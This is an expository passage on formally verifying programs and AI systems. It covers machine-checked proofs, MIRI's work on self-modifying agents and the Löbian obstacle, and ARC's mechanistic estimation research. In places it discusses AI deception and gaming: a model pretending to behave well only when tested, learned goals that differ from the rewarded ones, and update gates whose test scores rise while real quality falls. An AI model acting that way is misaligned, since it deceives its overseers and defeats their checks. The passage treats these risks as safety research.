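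De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof has limits, because it assumes that set theory is consistent and was checked by Lean's official kernel. A compiler fault could also make con-leche work incorrectly, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and prove that the translation follows the same checking method. Several independently written programs would now have to accept a false proof for it to go unnoticed, which makes an undetected bug very unlikely.

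Finding the proof took months, but checking the 61.6-gigabyte exported file took minutes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80. An older version of con-leche didn't support one of the definitions in the proof, so it gave no verdict, which a sound checker is allowed to do.

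So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before any of them could follow the argument. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected that the proof would take some time to digest. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a readable guide of 265 pages, but as of 22 November it was a draft that still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions.

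On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. The proof was readable but had no certificate, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### A machine that never stops

The proof also settles how a particular program behaves. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers that a computer can test one number at a time. In one version, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

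σ(n) ≤ H + e^H ln H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program could test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. It would stop only if the Riemann hypothesis were false.

Researchers have built a 744-state Turing machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) mention in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, their computer-checked study of much smaller machines. Since the hypothesis is true, the machine runs forever, which no amount of running it could have shown. This conclusion also depends on the machine's designers having encoded the hypothesis correctly, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

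Nobody wrote the proof with this machine in mind, and it does not help predict the machine's output, such as what is on the tape after a trillion steps.

### Questions without a formal claim

A checker needs a claim in a formal language, and for many questions about behavior nobody knows how to write one. Suppose a company lets an AI agent negotiate with its suppliers. The company can demand a proof that the agent never offers more than $10,000, because that claim is about numbers in a message. But it can't demand a proof that the agent negotiates honestly, because an agent can mislead a supplier without writing anything false. Whether it has done so depends on what the supplier already knew and how the supplier would interpret the words.

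The company could replace honesty with a rule it can define, such as never stating a price that differs from the one in its database. A certificate would then cover only that rule. The company could also block any message that lacks a proof of honesty, but then the agent would never send anything.

Some claims can be stated precisely but depend on facts that no proof can establish. "This patient's fever will be gone by Friday" is easy to state formally and to check on Friday. But a doctor choosing a treatment on Monday needs to know sooner, and any proof available on Monday would have to start from assumptions about how the patient's body will respond.

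## The view that an agent's aim can be trusted without foreseeing its moves

A checker needs a formal claim, but people often predict outcomes without one. If a grandmaster plays a beginner, you can be almost sure who will win without knowing the grandmaster's next move, because you know what she is trying to do and that she is good at it. Some researchers want to reason about programs in the same way and turn that reasoning into proofs.

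Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI calls the field *agent foundations*, where an *agent* is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov, so they can't have known what it would play. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. The programmers still had good reason to expect it to play well.

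As a program gets better at reaching a goal, we become less sure of its next action and more sure of the result. Yudkowsky calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have predicted its moves by working through its calculations, but that would mean simulating the program. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a second would take more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

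Knowing a program's goal lets you predict things that a forecast of its next move leaves out. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. You would make the same forecast for a program that picks its moves at random, but you expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad to you, you suspect that it is better than it looks, but the same move from the random program is probably bad.

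### Approving a successor

The same uncertainty arises when one program has to judge another. In Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection*, an agent designs a second agent or rewrites its own code. If the new version is cleverer, the old one has to approve it without being able to work out exactly what it will do. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this problem "robust delegation". They add that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

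The old version therefore has to prove a general statement, such as "for every action x, if the new version takes x, then x is safe", because it can't list the new version's actions and check them one by one. The actions appear in this statement only as the variable x, governed by the words "for every", which logicians call a *quantifier*.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. The system could require a proof that the update will never overwrite the file, however the update works and whatever else it does. One way to make this provable is to have the update act only when it has itself proved that the action is safe.

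Ordinary testing may not be reliable enough for a system that changes itself often. An agent that rewrote itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake each time, would make about a thousand serious mistakes.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proofs

Call the old version A and the new version B. Both use the same theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Each acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. To approve B, A might reason as follows:

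1. B's code shows that if B takes an action x, then T proves "x is safe".
2. If T proves "x is safe", then x is safe.
3. So every action B takes is safe.

A has to prove step 2 within T. Although A already relies on T for its own decisions, a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 is an obstacle to this proof. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X", then T also proves X.

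So A can establish step 2 only for actions that T already proves safe. A would have to prove in advance that every action B might take is safe, which is the case-by-case work that the general statement was supposed to avoid. If an action is unsafe, T has no proof that it is safe unless T proves something false.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's better-known 1931 result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X", and add to T the assumption that X is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove X. But if the enlarged theory were inconsistent, T would prove X, because deriving a contradiction from "X is false" proves X. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves X.

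The difficulty remains even when A has proved that an action, such as deleting the file, is unsafe. B would still delete the file if T also proved that deleting it is safe. To rule that out, A would have to prove that T is consistent.

A mathematician who believes that T proves only truths can see at once that B is safe, but A can use only what T proves. If B were limited to proofs below a certain length, A could check all of them to see which actions they support, which would amount to simulating B.

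Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the *Löbian obstacle*. They described agents as "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, as a tile repeats across a floor. The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid this.

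Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows what could go wrong if an agent trusted its own proofs completely. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button, on any day. Each day it may leave the job to the next day's agent if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

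### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T5 can approve a successor that uses T4, and that successor can approve one that uses T3. The fifth successor uses T0 and can't approve another in this way. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to build better agents.

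*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next. The agents' power to prove things never falls below a chosen level.

*Parametric polymorphism* uses a theory that contains an unspecified whole number κ. One of its axioms is that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose agent A has a successor, B, that acts only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. A can conclude only that nothing bad will happen for κ − 1 steps after B takes over. But A takes one step before then, and if it can prove that step safe, the total is κ steps. A has then met the same condition as B, using the same theory, and B can do the same with its own successor.

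The axiom is true for every number κ. It is trivially true for κ = 0, so everything the theory proves is true when κ = 0. This makes the axiom true for κ = 1, which makes it true for κ = 2, and so on. Someone who follows this argument can conclude that nothing bad will ever happen, because the agents' proof works for every κ. The agents can't draw that conclusion, because they would need to trust their own theory without the countdown.

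Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later proposed a variant called *model polymorphism*, and Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in the proof assistant HOL4. It depends on the assumption that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is the size of an uncountable set so large that it can't be built by combining a smaller number of smaller sets or by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set. A set of this size can contain a complete interpretation of HOL4's logic in which everything the logic proves is true. Ordinary set theory can't prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, unless set theory is inconsistent, but set theorists often assume that some do.

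In Fallenstein and Kumar's example, the operating system accepts an update only with a proof that, for every number t, if there is a nested series of t inaccessible cardinals, the update will stay safe through t further replacements. Trusting that proof requires assuming one more cardinal, but installing the update also uses up one replacement. So t + 1 cardinals are enough to show that the original system is safe through t + 1 replacements. The original system therefore meets the condition it imposes on its updates.

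To cover any number of replacements, we have to assume that such a series exists for every t. If that assumption were false, the proof would guarantee nothing. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the project was partly a test of whether theory alone gave the right picture of the engineering difficulties. It didn't, and the worst difficulties came from how HOL handles types. Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

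A less ambitious solution is to keep part of the system fixed. If no update may change the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, people have to establish only once that the mechanism is trustworthy. Weaver similarly suggested that a machine might be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes such a system. The agent rewrites the code it uses to search for proofs, but a trusted copy of Lean that the agent can't alter checks every result, regardless of what the agent reports about its own success. The drawback is that the agent can't improve the part that checks its work.

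The proof checker Milawa accepts a replacement for itself only with a proof that Milawa could already have proved everything the replacement accepts. The replacement can be faster, but it can't prove anything new.

Most self-improving systems use tests instead of proofs to decide which updates to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. Their proof uses another program that does the opposite of what is predicted of it, in this case a candidate update that behaves well only if the gate rejects it. A gate can still avoid bad updates by rejecting some good ones. The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem, because it affects even an agent willing to reject good successors.

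Moser and colleagues also showed that the guarantees return if "improvement" means a higher score on a limited set of tests. But they constructed a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, each update might fix one task that the tests cover and break two that they don't. After 20 updates, the agent would pass 20 more tests and be worse at 40 other tasks.

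### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to look for tiling theorems about agents that maximize expected value. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent wouldn't choose to modify it when given the chance.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that decides at the start what to do in every possible situation. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, as long as its results depend only on its behavior and not on how its code works. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later one.

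An agent that makes one decision at a time can have a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5, when it could have got $10 by rewriting itself beforehand to always press green.

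Demski and colleagues excluded such cases by assumption. They then proved that an agent deciding one step at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know its later actions. It knows only that it will choose them by the same rule as now.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best option. They compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". They hope to relax the assumptions with the help of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. They also say that such theorems are still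 far from being of much practical use.

### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

Löb's theorem can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

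If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program could simulate its opponent and copy what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another inside it, and neither program finishes. A program could instead cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect if the opponent's code differed by even a comment.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its theory proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

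When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. You might expect both searches to fail, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave a correct answer backed by a valid argument.

Let C be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of C would also prove that each of them cooperates, and their code would then make both cooperate. So the theory proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem it therefore proves C, and both programs can find that proof.

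We can also prove this without quoting Löb's theorem, which makes it clearer why the two programs don't wait forever. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then C". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose L is provable. Anyone can check the proof, so the statement "L is provable" is itself provable.
2. Together, L and "L is provable" imply C, so C is provable.
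3. If C is provable, both programs cooperate, so C is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then C is true. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
5. Since L is provable, steps 1 to 3 also show that C is provable and true.

The theorem helps here because the programs' own code makes "if C is provable, then C" true. A proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe, so the agents in the Löbian obstacle have nothing similar to rely on.

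The same reasoning can also prove mutual defection. If each program instead defects when it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, both defect.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and earn an extra point. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with a program that always cooperates. To prove that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom, that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't rule out FairBot finding a false proof and cooperating.

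A real program can't search proofs of unlimited length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. The proof of cooperation has to mention k, but writing k takes only about as many characters as k has digits, which is 333 in binary when k is 10^100. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than k, and it fits within the limit once k is large enough. For smaller k, both programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalised bounded cooperation of this kind in Lean.

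So we can prove the output of two programs that we haven't run, even when simply having them simulate each other would never produce an answer. Running them would be hopeless if they searched blindly, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of 100 characters to try.

Simulation can also work if programs occasionally act without simulating their opponent, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes. If each program cooperates immediately one time in ten, and otherwise copies its simulated opponent, the chain of simulations ends after ten levels on average and both cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played games of this kind by writing programs that parsed the opponent's code to decide what to do, and the models settled into approximate equilibria.

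### From Deep Blue to trained systems

Deep Blue's programmers had no proof that it would beat Kasparov. The theorem about alpha-beta pruning covers only the search, not whether the program's estimates of positions are accurate. Their confidence came from test games and experience with chess programs, and it could have been misplaced. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and it lost the first game of their 1997 match.

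In that first game, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move near the end. Murray Campbell, one of its programmers, later attributed it to a bug that had apparently made the program choose a move at random. Someone who trusted the program's aim would have looked for a deep reason behind the move, and by some accounts Kasparov did.

Yudkowsky describes the programmers' belief as "well-justified but abstract". A belief can be well justified without being proved, but its reliability then depends on the evidence. A chess program's past games are good evidence about its next game. Past performance is weaker evidence about a successor much more capable than anything people have tested, which is the case Vingean reflection is meant to handle.

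Even if you are certain about an agent's goal, you know little about what will happen along the way. If you know that Deep Blue will win, you still don't know whether it will sacrifice its queen. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules define every possible move and losing a queen does no harm if you win the game. But suppose a delivery company uses an agent whose aim is to get parcels to customers as fast as possible. You can expect the parcels to arrive quickly, but you can't assume the vans will stay off the pavement. A more capable agent may find faster routes that you would never have thought to forbid.

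Proofs of safety have the same gap, since they cover only what the definition of safety includes. The operating system could keep its one protected file and delete all the others.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that modern AI systems don't come with a goal that anyone can read. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search and could inspect the formula it used to score positions, but training a neural network produces a long list of numbers. The developers know which score the training rewarded, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn a high score on the training examples. The network also doesn't normally wait for a proof before it acts, so A couldn't take the first step of its argument about B.

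A trained system is in no better position to make that argument about itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improving systems lack a faithful model of how they process inputs, make mistakes and respond to changes in themselves. Without such a model, a system can't reliably predict what a modification will do.

Developers could still demand a certificate for every action, but they would then be relying on the checker, and the system's aim would no longer matter.

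## The view that estimates can stand in for proofs

A company that wants to know how often its neural network will fail can rarely get a proof, but a reliable estimate, such as one failure in ten million uses, would often be enough. The usual way to get an estimate is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures, but even ten million runs might produce none. Some researchers think we can do at least as well by working from the network's structure, without running it.

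### Prices for facts that nobody has computed

Standard probability theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. Every digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms would have to be certain of every digit, including those nobody has worked out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives such statements probabilities and improves them over time. The probabilities are prices in an imagined market with shares in every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. A slow process publishes theorems one by one, and traders buy and sell at the market's prices. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in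 polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Suppose the market always charged 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. As far as anyone has computed, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader could sell one share for each of a thousand digits, collect $150, and pay out about $100 once the digits became known. If she kept doing this, her profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 15 cents. Unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, its price has to approach 10 cents.

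Similar guarantees apply to programs. If a program's answers always lie between 1 and 10, a logical inductor learns to expect this for later inputs before anyone runs the program on them, even if nobody has proved that the range holds for every input.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets the definition. Each day it runs a growing collection of trading strategies and searches for prices at which the collection as a whole can gain almost nothing. But the guarantees concern only the long run, so you could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

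### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group led by Paul Christiano, is looking for estimates that are useful when resources are limited. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the common habit in mathematics of presuming that two things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

The earlier SAT example shows how this works. Its four conditions were "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c". If coin flips decide a, b and c, how likely are all four to hold?

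1. Each condition holds with probability 3/4. Presuming that they are independent gives (3/4)^4, or about 0.32.
2. Somebody points out that the first two conditions both hold exactly when a is true, and the last two exactly when a is false. Each of these has probability 1/2. Presuming that they are independent gives 0.25.
3. Somebody points out that a can't be both true and false. The answer is 0.

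Each remark is a *heuristic argument*. A *heuristic estimator* is a procedure that takes a quantity and some heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can give an answer that a later argument overturns. It also differs from sampling, because nobody had to try values of a, b and c. Researchers use similar reasoning about small Turing machines that nobody has proved to stop or run forever.

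Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If you expect that more thought will raise your estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, your estimate should be 0.4 now.

### Competing with sampling

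The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later adopted a more concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer describes it as the claim that for any type of computation and any degree of precision, some *mechanistic* estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances. Nobody has proved this, and Winer says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The main rule of mechanistic estimation is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

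His example is the share of whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three.) Suppose you factor 100 random numbers and 55 have an even number of factors. A sampler would estimate 55%. A mechanistic estimator might instead presume that each number independently has a 50% chance of having an even number of factors. The sample contains five more such numbers than expected, so the estimate is 50% plus five parts in 2^30.

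If the numbers behaved like coin flips, the true share would typically be within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%, and the mechanistic estimate would be far better than the sampler's. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the imbalance between the two kinds of number grows hardly faster than it would for coin flips. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis therefore shows that the imbalance stays small in the long run, but not that the numbers behave like independent coin flips in every other respect. The same estimator would do badly if there were a large imbalance and nobody had supplied an explanation for it. ARC is betting that someone could always supply one.

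### One unit, then two, then a layer

A *unit* in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The weighted sum is then also Gaussian, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. The average ReLU output for a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s/√(2π), so this unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. We can calculate this without running any inputs through the unit, whereas averaging its output over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

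Estimating gets harder with a second layer. We add another unit that takes the same inputs with weights 4 and 3, and a third that subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0, so we need its standard deviation to estimate the third unit's average output. The first two units share their inputs, and their outputs usually rise and fall together. If we ignored this and treated the outputs as independent, we would get a standard deviation of 4.13 and an estimate of 1.65. Accounting for it reduces the standard deviation to 0.97 and the estimate to 0.39. The exact answer is 0.28. Our estimate is still too high because we used the Gaussian formula and the difference isn't Gaussian.

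This error is smaller in a wide random network, where each unit sums hundreds of weakly related outputs and the result is close to Gaussian. *Cumulants* of third order and above measure the remaining departure, because they are all zero for a Gaussian distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, used *cumulant propagation*, a method that ARC introduced in 2022. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit takes in all the outputs of the layer before. The method goes like this:

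1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the sums in the next layer. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Approximate the ReLU function by a series of polynomials, and use the series to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, up to some chosen order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the mean at the end.

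For a network with n units in each layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. The covariance between two different units in a wide random network is small, so cutting the series short adds little error. But a unit's own variance isn't small, so the algorithm has to calculate it more exactly. Without this correction and one other, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

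### How much faster it is

Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to reach an error of ε, and each input takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε². The theorem covers networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, and it holds as the width grows. It also assumes that the function in each unit is a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, and that ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

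The experiments used ReLU networks that were 256 units wide. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times as efficient, and some estimates took less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

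The method is especially useful for rare events. Our first unit's sum has a standard deviation of 5, so a formula gives the chance that it exceeds 25 as about one in 3.5 million. A few thousand random inputs would almost certainly include no examples. Wu and colleagues tested the method on whole networks by estimating how often a value in the last layer exceeded 3. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, their estimates were typically within 30% of the truth for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Such events are a hundred times rarer than sampling could usefully detect.

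Because the estimates vary smoothly with the weights, they can also be used for training. The researchers trained a small network to imitate a larger random one without running either on sample inputs. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had some success with other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that are competitive with sampling at estimating, for example, the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random list of three-variable conditions.

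The algorithms use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling. But according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they often take longer to run, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows". It invited the public to improve on them by any means, including sampling, though it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

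The first main round used networks 256 units wide with 32 layers. The organizers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that a version of cumulant propagation limited to first- and second-order cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling, and that higher orders didn't close the gap. For the second round, the organizers switched to networks 1,024 units wide with 16 layers, partly to give cumulant propagation a better chance. In *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo reported being in about tenth place in that round with a third-order version. The contest's results so far don't support ARC's expectation for deep networks, but they don't rule out a better mechanistic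 method.

### What a proof would add

Wu and colleagues proved their theorem, but it concerns only the average error over all random choices of weights. The error for your particular network could be much larger, and the algorithm's output wouldn't show it. A proof that your network's average output lies between 1.9 and 2.1 would guarantee that range, even if someone had chosen the weights to mislead you. Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for some small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

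An estimate also comes without a certificate. You can check an estimated failure rate of 10% by sampling, but if an algorithm estimates that your network fails once in a trillion uses, you can't run the network often enough to check. You would have to rely on the algorithm's record on more common events, or on someone's argument that the algorithm works. Even a correct estimate of one in a trillion doesn't rule out the failure, whereas an invariant can.

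### Whether every coincidence has a reason

ARC's programme depends on the idea that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect a reason.

In 2023 ARC turned this into a precise claim, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*. It concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits as input, give 3n bits as output and never give the same output for two different inputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros makes the circuit C give an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a checking program V that runs in polynomial time and meets two conditions:

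- If C has the property P, there is some explanation π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept C.
- For at least 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

The property would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. If the outputs were independent, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

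V may accept some circuits that lack the property P, as long as it accepts no more than 1% of random circuits. Without this allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Whether C has P is a coNP question, since a single input that breaks the rule proves that the answer is "no". It is also as hard as any question in coNP. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, its explanations would be certificates for "yes", so this question, and with it every other question in coNP, would also be in NP.

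The actual conjecture is weaker and could be true even if NP and coNP differ. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true. Refuting it would therefore be very hard, because a refutation would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP.

Nobody has proved the conjecture either. ARC's researchers proved a similar statement about triangles in random graphs, but they found it too simple to be informative. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) took a first step towards a version for neural networks. Such a version needs random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a strange pattern might not be much of a coincidence.

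They showed that wide, deep random networks behave this way exactly when the function in each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian. ReLU averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so a ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth. Subtracting that average from ReLU solves the problem. They suggest applying the conjecture to such networks, with the property being that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output.

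Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that a proof would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable traces. If the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

### Networks that have learned something

The conjecture concerns random circuits, but people want to know about trained networks. Training creates patterns among the weights, so departures from a Gaussian that hardly matter in a random network may become important. The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be updating the estimate each time training changes the weights. An extra input called *advice* would specify which patterns the estimator should track.

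The advice probably can't come from the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so that reading it reveals no more than running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each pattern as it forms. In his account of the research, Winer admitted that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

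David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came away very sceptical of the plan. He worried most about finding the explanations. If a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in American history, not in the network, so we have to accept the pairing as a fact about the training data. But if we can accept facts without explanation, we might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and we would then miss a model that was only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate the two kinds of fact.

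He also thought a search for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two facts. A search that favors deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering gravity and never find why the model behaves well.

Jacob Hilton, who leads ARC's research with Christiano, partly agreed. He accepted that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of facts about the outside world, but thought it would be easier to tackle once researchers had a working theory of explanations. He also argued that a theory that could explain neural networks would probably be useful even if the full plan failed.

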